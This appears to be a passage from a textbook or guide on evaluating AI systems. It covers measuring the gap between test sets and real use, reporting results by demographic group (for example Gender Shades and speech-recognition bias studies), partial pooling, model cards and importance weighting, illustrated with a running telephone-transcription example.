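An evaluator can't find out who is missing from a dataset without knowing something about who is in it, and collecting that information can put people at risk. WildChat's publishers released only coarse locations and scrambled addresses, and tried to delete names and phone numbers. As a result, nobody can check its users' ages. The deletion was also incomplete, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* recounts that other researchers reported further personal information to the publishers, who took steps to remove it. PRISM links detailed personal profiles to conversations about religion and politics, which makes it far more informative than WildChat but also more sensitive.

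FHIBE is a compromise between describing its participants and protecting their privacy. Sony asked for pronouns instead of gender identity because people share their pronouns more openly. Participants could decline to answer questions about disability and pregnancy, and Hutiri and Hoag explain that Sony publishes those answers only as totals. An outsider can therefore learn how many disabled people the dataset includes, but can't test whether a model works for them. Sony could run these tests itself and publish the results by group.

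Publishing only group results is difficult when groups are small. In the Copilot study, every published figure covers more than 200 users. To report on a group that makes up 2% of users, an evaluator following that rule would need a random sample of more than 10,000 people or would have to recruit the group directly, which means asking people about the sensitive attribute before they join.

The telephone company needs less than this. It could ask callers who agree to recording one optional question about the languages they grew up speaking, and store the answers separately from names and account numbers. Some will decline to answer, and the company should keep their calls in the test set and report accuracy on those calls separately. Dropping them would leave another gap like the one left by callers who refuse recording.

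## Measuring the gap between a test set and real use

Every source of test inputs leaves someone out, so an evaluator needs to know how much the finished test set differs from real use. The evaluator can sort inputs from both into named categories and compare each category's share. An evaluator who doesn't know which categories matter can compare the inputs themselves, either by training a classifier to tell them apart or by computing a statistical distance. Neither approach needs reference answers, so both usually cost much less than scoring the system on new data.

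### Comparing shares by category

The telephone company could sort its archive and a sample of calls to its order line by accent. Group A makes 80% of the archive's calls and 40% of the line's, and group B makes the rest. The total variation distance summarises such a comparison as half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

½ × (|0.8 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.6|) = 0.4

The distance is 0 when all the shares match and 1 when the two sets have no category in common. A value of 0.4 means the company would have to replace 40% of the archive calls to match the shares on the line.

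General-purpose systems need a much longer list of categories. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, audited benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks step by step in an environment such as a web browser. They compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. They sorted the tasks into 23 job families ("domains") and 41 work activities ("skills") taken from O\*NET, the occupational database that GDPval's designers also used.

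GPT-5 read each task alongside the list of categories and picked all that applied. Wang and colleagues then calculated coverage:

coverage = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|

Here φ(E) is the set of categories that at least one task in the collection E maps to, and P(T) is the set of all categories in the taxonomy T. Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of 23 domains (56.5%) and 35 of 41 skills (85.4%). Skill coverage is higher because a task from a single occupation may involve several skills that many occupations share.

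These percentages depend on how finely the taxonomy divides work. GDPval covers 11 of the 23 job families, as many as any other benchmark in the audit, but its tasks cover only 44 occupations, about 6% of the 743 in the taxonomy that involve computer use. A category also counts as covered even if it has only one task, so coverage doesn't measure whether the test set has a sensible number of tasks of each kind.

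Wang and colleagues therefore also compared each field's share of benchmark examples with its share of employment. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment by their count. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%. Among skills, the benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which have 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Few benchmark tasks involve interacting with other people.

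The researchers attribute this pattern to benchmark designers' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and check. They accept that better programming could speed up work in other fields, but argue that programming tests miss much of what is particular to those fields.

The smaller shares are uncertain. In a check of 90 tasks, human annotators agreed with about 90% of GPT-5's choices, and some disagreements had no clear answer, such as whether building a music recommendation system belongs to media or computing. An error rate near 10% could hardly produce the heavy concentration in computing, but it is several times larger than management's whole share.

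GPT-5 also mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. To save money, the researchers sampled large benchmarks in small batches until new tasks added little coverage. WebShop has 12,251 tasks and TravelPlanner has 1,000, but each supplied 300. The shares therefore describe a sample in which a benchmark's size has little effect on its weight, and they do not reflect how often developers use each benchmark.

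### Employment and actual use as targets

The audit gives good evidence that agent benchmarks do not resemble the US labour market. This does not establish whether they misrepresent what people use AI for, because people use AI much more for some kinds of work than for others. Benchmarks can also be compared with published usage statistics.

In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude, matched February conversations to the occupations that usually do such work. The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users and compares them with US employment.

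| Share of | Computing and mathematics | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Agent benchmark examples | The largest share | 1.4% |
| US employment, according to Anthropic | 4% | 7% |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | 35% | 5% |
| Claude sessions, June edition | About 30% | 4% |
| Claude users surveyed | About 30% | 23% |

Against employment, the benchmarks contain far too much computing. Against Claude's use, a heavy emphasis on computing looks reasonable. Management is under-represented on both measures, by a factor of about five against employment and three against use. (Anthropic's 4% for computing is well below Wang and colleagues' 7.6%, although both cite the same federal employment survey, so they presumably counted workers differently.)

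The survey also shows a problem with categorizing use by occupation. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other tasks. A benchmark for managers might therefore need more spreadsheet and email tasks and fewer management tasks.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from personal accounts. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Only 4.2% of messages over the study period concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study. Part of that difference arises because the Claude study excluded queries with no link to an occupation. But even among work-related ChatGPT messages, all technical help, including mathematics and data analysis, accounted for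 only about 10% in July 2025, while writing accounted for 40%.

The choice of product affects these statistics too. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers use up to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. It warns that it probably under-represents business and technical use. Programming with Claude has been moving from Anthropic's chat service to its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. An evaluator who looked only at chat logs could conclude that people were programming less with AI when they had just changed tools.

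Use also varies by place and time. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), messages about images and other media made up 7.8% of ChatGPT use worldwide but more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The share of Claude conversations that are personal rises from about 35% on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, and tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A target based on one week of logs may therefore be wrong for the rest of the year.

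Public conversation data let outsiders repeat this work, but the data have their own bias. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) matched WildChat conversations to US occupations and found that the arts ranked first instead of computing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) found that self-expression, which includes role play and small talk, made up 41% of non-work use among WildChat's Australian users, compared with 11% in OpenAI's global figures. WildChat's users are unusual, so most of that difference may have little to do with Australia.

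An earlier audit, *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025), started from real usage. Miller and Tang took the 100 most common tasks in Claude data, which made up just over half of all prompts, and assigned them to six capabilities, such as summarising and reviewing work. They then looked for benchmarks that tested each capability realistically, and selected one each for four of the six.

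Usage is a flawed target because people stop asking for things that a system does badly. Somerstep and colleagues found less use in legal services than in any other white-collar field. If that is because models give poor legal answers, a test set matched to current use would contain few legal questions and hide the problem. Employment, or employment multiplied by wages, is therefore a better target for studying which jobs AI might affect. For a claim about an existing product, the product's own traffic is better than either, so the telephone company should compare its archive with its order line, not with national statistics.

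### Classifiers that compare two sets of inputs

A comparison of shares can find only differences that the categories capture. If the company sorts calls by accent, it will not notice that its customers call from noisier places. A **two-sample classifier** can search for differences that nobody has defined a category for.

The company could mix 1,000 archive calls with 1,000 calls from the line and label each call with its origin. It could then train a classifier on half of them to guess the origin and measure its accuracy on the other half. If both sets came from the same distribution, the accuracy would be 50%, apart from luck. With 1,000 held-out calls, luck could move it by about 3 points either way (at 95% confidence), so an accuracy of 55% would be good evidence of a difference.

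The result has a direct connection to the total variation distance, d. When the two sets are the same size, the best accuracy any classifier can achieve is

(1 + d) / 2

A classifier that used only accent would label accent A calls "archive" and accent B calls "order line". It would be right on 80% of archive calls and 60% of order line calls, or 70% overall, which matches the formula for d = 0.4. A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so its accuracy gives a lower bound on the distance, subject to sampling error. Low accuracy can mean that the sets are similar or that the classifier is weak.

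The company should keep all of a caller's recordings in the same half, or the classifier may simply learn to recognise voices. It should also listen to the calls the classifier most confidently assigns to the line. These are probably the kinds of call the archive lacks, and a person can judge whether the difference matters.

### How MAUVE measures distance

**MAUVE** compares two collections of text and gives one number. Researchers designed it in 2021 to compare machine-written text with human writing, but it works on any two collections. It uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, so that texts with similar content have nearby embeddings. It then groups nearby texts from both collections into clusters and calculates what share of each collection falls in each cluster. These shares, P and Q, work like the accent shares, except that an algorithm chooses the categories.

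The next step blends the two sets of shares in varying proportions:

R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ between 0 and 1

For each blend, MAUVE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how badly R describes P and how badly it describes Q. The divergence is zero for a perfect description and large when P or Q has many texts in clusters where R has few. MAUVE converts the two divergences into scores between 0 and 1, plots them against each other as λ changes, and reports the area under the curve. A value of 1 means the shares are identical, and a value near 0 means they barely overlap.

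If the clusters separated the company's calls by accent and nothing else, MAUVE would be about 0.74 with its usual settings. That number has no natural unit, and it changes with the embedding model, the number of clusters and the size of the samples. An evaluator should therefore also calculate MAUVE for two random samples from the same source, to find out what score to expect when there is no underlying difference.

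### LENS and the cost of mismatched prompts

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used MAUVE to measure how much real requests vary. Their framework, LENS, takes the first message of English-language conversations in WildChat and divides these prompts in three ways: by time, into 12 periods labeled months; by user, into eight groups based on when users arrived and how often they wrote; and by location, into nine regions, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

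The researchers paired these sets to create 192 settings, each with training prompts from one set and test prompts from another. They fine-tuned three models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models in total. The example answers for training were the replies that OpenAI's models had given in WildChat. In each setting, a model trained on mismatched prompts was compared with an "oracle", the same base model trained on prompts that matched the test. Both answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

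| Prompts differ by | Settings | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples of WildChat prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96, so all three differences are much larger than chance would produce. A test set built from one region's prompts would represent another region very poorly, at least among WildChat's users. Some of the difference between regions may come from a few prolific users in each region rather than from geography.

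The paper summarises its results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model whose answers were always slightly worse would lose every comparison but might still satisfy most users. For mismatches across time, the model lost about 54% of comparisons, excluding ties, which is only slightly worse than the 50% expected from two equally good models.

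Across settings, the losses also do not follow the distances. User groups were closer together than time periods by MAUVE, but their loss rate was twice as high. One likely reason is that in the time settings, the oracle trained on all months up to the test month, so much of its data came from the same months as the mismatched model's. In the other settings, the two models trained on separate groups. Frequent users also tended to send one template repeatedly with small changes, so an oracle may have trained on near-copies of its test prompts. Within the time settings, where the design stayed the same, distance and losses both grew as the delay increased.

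The models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each had at most 10,000 training examples from WildChat. The largest lost about as often as the others, but the range of sizes is too narrow to predict how well far larger models would do. LENS also varies a model's training data, while an evaluator usually has a finished model and wants to know whether the test data are suitable. The distances are relevant to that question, but the loss rates can't be used to estimate how inaccurate a test score would be.

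On the same prompts, perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, detected little more difference than between random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the models had already been trained on so much text that few prompts were hard to predict. They also read 30 pairs of prompts for each kind of difference and noticed that later prompts were longer and specified the format of the answer in more detail. An evaluator could act on that observation by adding longer prompts, but couldn't tell from a MAUVE of 0.54 what to change.

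### Why distance does not predict the change in score

Some differences between a test set and real use have no effect on a score. Suppose every archive recording begins with an announcement that calls may be recorded, and calls on the new line do not. A classifier could tell the two sets apart perfectly, but the transcription system might handle both equally well.

When the categories are known and accuracy within each one stays the same, the distance does set a limit:

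change in score ≤ d × (highest category accuracy − lowest category accuracy)

For the telephone system, the limit is 8 points, which equals its drop from 91% to 83%. The rival system described earlier is almost equally accurate on both accents and loses only 0.8 points on the same two sets of calls. The distance depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for both systems.

A model's scores can differ widely between categories. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) contains 480 questions about professional knowledge in 116 occupations. Leading models correctly answered about 79% of the questions for healthcare practitioners, but only about 40% of those for office and administrative staff. Moving a quarter of a test from office work to healthcare would raise a leading model's score by about 10 percentage points. When Krishnan and colleagues reweighted the results by each occupation's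 total wages, the scores changed little. This is only weak evidence that the mix of questions doesn't matter, because they had already used total wages to set the number of questions for each group of occupations.

The distance can also be small when the problem is serious. In the example of callers who say "please don't cancel my order", a rise from 0.5% of calls to 5% used up half of the company's 1% limit on wrong cancellations. But the distance is only 0.045, so even a perfect two-sample classifier would be right about 52% of the time, and 1,000 held-out calls would be too few to distinguish that from guessing. MAUVE might not detect the change, because requests to cancel and requests not to cancel are about the same subject and could fall into the same cluster.

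A conditional shift, such as the new product name that sounds like an ordinary word, can change the score even if the inputs in the test set and in real use have the same distribution. A perfect classifier could not detect the shift from the recordings, because only the correct answers have changed.

The company can use these audits to decide which calls to label next. If its classifier flags calls from busy streets, for example, reference transcripts for 50 of them would be enough to reveal a fall in accuracy from 95% to 75%. The company could then correct the archive score by weighting each kind of call by its share of the calls on the line.

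## Reporting results by group, region and condition

An evaluator can sort test inputs into categories and score the system on each category before combining the results into one number. Barocas, Guo and colleagues call this a **disaggregated evaluation** when the categories are groups of people (*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, 2021). The same method works for regions and for conditions such as background noise. The US Food and Drug Administration already requires researchers to report clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

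### Choosing groups, comparisons and participants

Barocas and colleagues first distinguish disaggregated evaluations by their goal. An exploratory evaluation looks for possible gaps between groups, while a confirmatory one tests a hypothesis stated in advance and has to account for everything else that could affect performance. Accounting for all those factors is hard, so they regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

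Either the development team or outsiders can design the evaluation. The team knows how the parts of its system fit together, but outsiders may have more credibility and may notice groups that the team overlooked. The people in those groups also have a stake, and some may not want anyone to keep a dataset that records their race or disability, whatever a test might reveal.

People in the groups being tested may have views on what counts as a correct answer. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, tested six commercial transcription services on people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They also surveyed seven members of a support group about their experiences and preferences. A speaker with aphasia may stutter, say "um" and restart a sentence. Some services delete these words and others keep them,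 so a service's error rate depends partly on whether the reference transcript includes them. Mei and colleagues recommend scoring against several versions of the reference.

Evaluators often choose a few groups that already face disadvantages, because the system's errors could make those disadvantages worse. Barocas and colleagues also want results for intersections of groups, such as Black women. Other factors may differ between the groups, and holding them constant can hide a problem. Poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a test done only in good light would miss that gap. Testing every group in a range of lighting reveals more but needs more data.

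The evaluator then needs a metric and a way to compare groups on it. If a face-recognition lock wrongly locks out 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people, the absolute gap is 9 percentage points, but non-binary people are ten times as likely to be locked out. Error rates make such gaps easier to see than accuracies do, because 99% and 90% both look high. The evaluator needs to compare separately how often the lock wrongly admits strangers, since those errors harm the employer.

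Finally, each result needs a measure of uncertainty that accounts for multiple recordings from the same person. Mixed-effects regression can do this and also adjust for factors that are more common in some groups than in others.

### Gender Shades

The best-known disaggregated evaluation tested software that labels faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that about 80% of the people in one existing face dataset and 86% in another had lighter skin. They therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. They tested three companies' classifiers in April and May 2017.

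| Group | Share of people | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for more than 60% of each classifier's errors. Reporting results by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but 0.7% of the men and 34.5% of the women.

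The African photographs varied more in quality, which could have explained part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African politicians, whose photographs were more consistent. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is good evidence against image quality as the main cause, although the subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women. A classifier that misclassified 10% of lighter-skinned women would still have a 6% chance of getting all 27 right.

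*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts a 2019 follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, who found that the companies had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps. The 2017 figures are therefore out of date, but tests on FHIBE in 2025 still showed differences by skin tone and age in models for other visual tasks.

### Speech recognition from 2020 to 2026

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched 2,141 audio snippets from each group by the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. The services got more than half the words wrong, on average, in 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers' snippets.

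To look for a cause, the researchers ran publicly available language models on the human transcripts. These models predicted Black speakers' words slightly better than white speakers' words, so vocabulary and grammar did not seem to explain the gap. The gap was just as large on identical phrases, which suggested that the cause was in the part of each system that processes sound. But the recordings of Black and white speakers came from separate projects, so differences in recording could also have contributed.

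*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer or widely used models on speech from Americans who all read from the same set of prompts. Every model had a higher error rate for Black speakers than for any other ethnic group. The table compares word error rates from the two studies.

| Speech and system | Black speakers | White speakers | Gap | Ratio |
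|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, average of five services (2020) | 35% | 19% | 16 points | 1.8 |
| Interviews, Microsoft, the best service (2020) | 27% | 15% | 12 points | 1.8 |
| Read prompts, Whisper-large-v3 (2026) | 10.3% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Read prompts, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2026) | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

A buyer who looked only at the gap or the ratio would choose Whisper, even though Qwen makes fewer errors for both groups. Whisper's small gap also depends on which groups are compared. Across all seven ethnic groups, its highest error rate was 3.1 times its lowest, so it made far fewer errors for some groups than for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's error rate along with the relative gap.

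Error rates have fallen since 2020 partly because the speech being tested is easier. People speak more clearly and predictably when they read aloud. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) reports word error rates between 28.5% and 56.4% on conversational speech, though the five systems it tested were small or old.

Progress on accents is also uneven. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets, and in one of those, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. With 16 systems, only a strong trend would be significant,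 so the gap may have shrunk somewhat in the other six datasets.

Performance on a minority accent sometimes worsened by as much as 65 points from one generation of systems to the next. Metzger and colleagues suggest this may be because developers use benchmarks partly to check that a new model has not become worse, but only 12 of the 61 benchmark evaluations in the systems' technical reports took any account of accent diversity.

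A larger model in the same family can perform worse for one group. Whisper's error rate on Indian-accented English fell from 17.6% in the small version to 13.2% in the medium version, then rose to 19.0% in large-v3. The largest model often inserted words nobody had said, sometimes repeating a phrase over and over.

Ginjala and colleagues also varied the audio conditions. In quiet recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the smallest relative gap between accents of the nine models. With moderate background noise, its error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but fell from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. More severe damage to the audio often narrowed the relative gaps because the transcripts became poor for every group. The telephone company should therefore report accuracy for each accent both indoors and on the street.

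### Global MMLU and culturally specific questions

For language models, an evaluator can group the questions as well as the people. MMLU is a widely used English test with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and developers often translate it to test other languages. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each subject. At least three annotators read each question, and they marked it as culturally sensitive if a majority judged that it required knowledge of a culture, region or dialect. They marked 792 questions, or 28%.

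Of the questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5% were Western, and about three-quarters of the Western questions that named a country required knowledge of the United States. A model's score in Swahili may therefore depend partly on how well it answers questions about American institutions.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the sensitive questions and the remaining "agnostic" ones. There were an average of 3.4 rank changes per language on the agnostic questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. The researchers attribute the difference to cultural knowledge.

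Some of the difference between the rankings on sensitive and agnostic questions would probably have appeared even if culture had no effect. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them will be close to the full ranking. The mix of subjects also differs. Humanities supply 56% of the sensitive questions and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and mathematics supply 3% and 45%. A model that is strong in history but weak in mathematics would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions regardless of culture. An evaluator could separate the effect of culture from that of subject by comparing equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic questions within each subject.

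Accuracy was lowest and varied most in languages with little training data. Some of that variation may come from the test, since reviewers edited 37% of the machine translations they checked. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but separating the questions is still useful.

Newer speech systems pass audio to a language model pretrained on text. Ginjala and colleagues thought this might favour speakers of standard English, but it did not widen gaps between ethnic groups overall. Across first-language groups, the highest error rate was up to 15 times the lowest for Whisper models, and at most 5.4 times for models built on a pretrained language model.

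### How group results can mislead

Small groups and many comparisons produce gaps by chance. Suppose the telephone company tests 50 calls from each of 12 regions, and the system's true accuracy is 85% in all of them. Measured accuracy in the best and worst regions will differ by about 16 points on average. If the company tests each region against the known average at the usual 5% level, there is a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) that at least one will look significantly different.

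Mei and colleagues address this with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. The evaluator sorts the 12 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of 0.05 × k/12, which is about 0.0042 for the smallest and 0.0083 for the second. The evaluator then finds the last p-value that meets its limit and reports the gaps for that p-value and all those before it.

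The measured gap for the worst-performing group tends to exaggerate the true one, because the group may have come last partly through bad luck. Testing the same group again on fresh data removes this bias.

**Differences in difficulty** can create an accuracy gap between groups even if the system is equally accurate for each group on similar inputs. Suppose the system is 95% accurate on short orders and 75% accurate on long complaints, whatever the caller's age. If complaints make up 20% of younger people's calls and 70% of older people's, and the rest are orders, accuracy will be 91% for younger callers and 81% for older ones.

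Both ways of reporting this are useful. Overall, older callers get more bad transcripts, which matters when the company decides whether to use the system. Within each type of call, results are equal across age groups, so its engineers should work on complaint calls rather than older voices. Mei and colleagues made the second kind of comparison, matching speakers with and without aphasia on age, education, background noise and other factors, and the gap in error rates remained.

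### Partial pooling

With only 20 calls from a region, the company could report a very noisy result or merge the region with others and lose it altogether. **Partial pooling** is a compromise that moves each group's result towards the average, and moves small groups furthest. In its simplest form, the estimate for a group is

w × (group's own accuracy) + (1 − w) × (average accuracy)

where

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

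Here τ is the standard deviation of true accuracy across groups, s² is the variance of a single result, and n is the number of independent calls. Mixed-effects models estimate τ from the data, but suppose the company knows that average accuracy is 85% and τ is 6 points. For right-or-wrong results, s² is about 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.1275.

| Region | Calls | Measured accuracy | Weight, w | Partially pooled estimate |
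|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 60% | 0.36 | 76% |
| East | 20 | 100% | 0.36 | 90% |
| West | 290 | 75% | 0.89 | 76% |

North and West have the same estimate even though their measured accuracies are 15 points apart. North's result comes from only 20 calls, so the formula treats much of its shortfall as luck. North's estimate has a standard error of about 5 points, compared with 8 for its measured accuracy.

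Partial pooling may hide a real failure. If the true accuracy in North is 60%, the estimate of 76% is 16 percentage points too high. The formula assumes that true accuracies cluster around 85%, and 60% is more than four standard deviations below that. The company should therefore publish the measured accuracy and number of calls beside the pooled estimate, and collect more calls from North before relying on either. The method also needs enough groups to estimate τ, so it would add little to a comparison of only two accents.

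### Disagreement among raters

Groups can also disagree about which answer is right. Lora Aroyo and colleagues published the DICES dataset in 2023 to study such disagreement about chatbot safety. In one part of the dataset, more than 100 people rated each of 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The dataset includes the raters' gender, age group and ethnicity, so an evaluator can compare how groups rated a conversation instead of reducing the ratings to one label.

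Suppose 100 people rate a reply as safe or unsafe. Fourteen of the 20 people in one group call it unsafe, as do 16 of the other 80. Overall, 30% call it unsafe, so a majority vote labels it safe. A test that uses this label would count the reply as acceptable, even though 70% of one group called it unsafe. Reporting the two groups' rates separately, as 70% and 20%, shows the disagreement, so the people responsible for the system can decide how to act on it.

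Having these 20 people rate more conversations would show more precisely how they differ from the rest, but a sample more typical of their group would require more raters. The same issue affects Global MMLU, where different annotators might have voted differently on which questions were culturally sensitive.

### Whether fixed categories misdescribe people

Critics object that reporting results by group forces people into categories that don't fit them. Buolamwini and Gebru used only "male" and "female" because the classifiers did, and they assigned these labels based on names, titles and appearance. According to *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), Scheuerman and colleagues found in 2019 that commercial services were less accurate for transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. A table with rows for only men and women does not show these failures. Barocas and colleagues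 add that racial and gender categories vary between societies and over time, and that guessing a person's category can be inaccurate and stigmatizing.

Evaluators can measure a more specific property than race. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type because people within one racial category can have very different skin. Koenecke and colleagues counted features of African American Vernacular English in 150 snippets. The features were rarest in Rochester, New York, where the median error rate for Black speakers was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento. They were most common in Princeville, North Carolina, where the median was 38%, a difference that the average for all Black speakers does not show.

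Measured properties such as dialect or skin type can't entirely replace social categories. Discrimination is often based on race or gender, so a report that covered only measured properties might not reveal that a system's errors mainly affect people who already face discrimination. Where possible, an evaluator should let people describe themselves, report results by those categories, and then use measured properties to look for the cause of any gap.

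### What to record in a model card or data statement

Readers can judge a group result only if they know how the evaluator produced it. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed **model cards**, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its performance by group. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman had proposed **data statements** in 2018 to describe a dataset's speakers, annotators and language varieties. The telephone company could combine the two.

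| Item | What the company records |
|---|---|
| System | Version, settings and test dates |
| Source of calls | How it chose the calls, and how many callers refused recording |
| Groups | The question callers answered about their languages, and results for those who declined |
| Sample | Number of callers as well as calls in each group |
| Conditions | Results indoors and on the street, for each accent |
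| Results | Error rates with intervals, both measured and partially pooled |
| Comparisons | Every comparison it made, including those that found no gap |
| Reference transcripts | Who wrote them, and whether "um" and false starts count |
| Gaps in coverage | Groups with too few callers to report |

Publishing the test data as well would let others check the results, but it could expose callers or help someone build a harmful system. Buolamwini and Gebru limited their photographs to non-commercial research, so a company has to build its own version of the dataset to test a product. The telephone company could keep its recordings private and publish the number of calls, callers and errors for each group that is large enough to protect callers' identities.

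## Reweighting test results to match the deployment population

The telephone company knows how accurate its system is on each accent in the archive, and how common each accent is on its order line. It can estimate accuracy on the line without labelling any new calls by giving more weight to archive calls whose accents are more common on the line than in the archive. Statisticians call this importance weighting. It fully corrects for differences in how often each kind of input occurs, but not for changes in how well the system handles a given kind.

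### The importance-weighted estimate

The importance weight of an input is its frequency in the target population, T, divided by its frequency in the source of the test set, S:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) is the same in both populations, so the expected loss on the target is

L_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

= Σ p_S(x) × [p_T(x) / p_S(x)] × p(y|x) ℓ(h(x), y)

= E_S[w(X) ℓ(h(X), Y)]

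The second line just multiplies and divides by p_S(x). The result is an average over the source, so an evaluator can estimate it from n labelled test examples:

L̂_T(h) = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed this ratio for weighting the data used to fit a model. In large samples, it is the best weight if the chosen type of model cannot represent the true relation between inputs and answers, but equal weights are better if it can. This exception does not apply to testing, because even a well-specified model's average loss depends on the mix of inputs if its loss is higher on some inputs than on others.

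The derivation requires covariate shift and test examples wherever the target has inputs. If the archive had no calls from group B, no weighting could make up for the missing calls. The weighted sum would count only group A's correct calls and come to 38%, and rescaling the weights to average 1 would give 95%, which is the accuracy for group A alone. Archive calls of a kind that the order line never receives are less of a problem. They get a weight of zero, so their labels are wasted but they don't bias the estimate.

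**Post-stratification** is the simplest form of importance weighting, in which every input in a category gets the same weight. Accent A makes up 80% of the archive and 40% of the line, so each of its calls gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Accent B makes up 20% and 60%, so its weight is 3. With 800 calls from A and 200 from B, the weighted accuracy is

(800 × 0.5 × 95% + 200 × 3 × 75%) / 1,000 = 83%

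compared with 91% before weighting.

A different random draw might contain 820 calls from A and 180 from B, with the same accuracy within each group. The weights would then add up to 950, so dividing by 1,000 would give about 79%, while dividing by the sum of the weights would give about 84%. Post-stratification calculates the weights from the actual counts in the sample, so it would give 83% again, which makes it the better choice when the evaluator has categories.

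### How weighting reduces precision

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few calls. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.5² + 200 × 3²) = 500

Reweighting raises the standard error of the score from about 0.9 points to 1.9 points. An ordinary sample of 500 calls would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The weighted score's error is higher because the group B calls, which have the largest weights, also have the least predictable results. About 400 random calls from the order line would give the same precision as the 1,000 reweighted archive calls.

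Large weights can also make a typical estimate too optimistic. Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which several weighted estimates consistently understated the expected error. This is probably because most samples contain too few of the rare inputs that account for much of the loss. The occasional sample with too many gives a much higher error estimate, so the estimates may still be right on average.

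### When accuracy changes within a group

Suppose that callers with accent B also have worse phone lines than the B speakers in the archive, and accuracy on their calls falls to 60%. The true accuracy on the order line is

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 60% = 74%.

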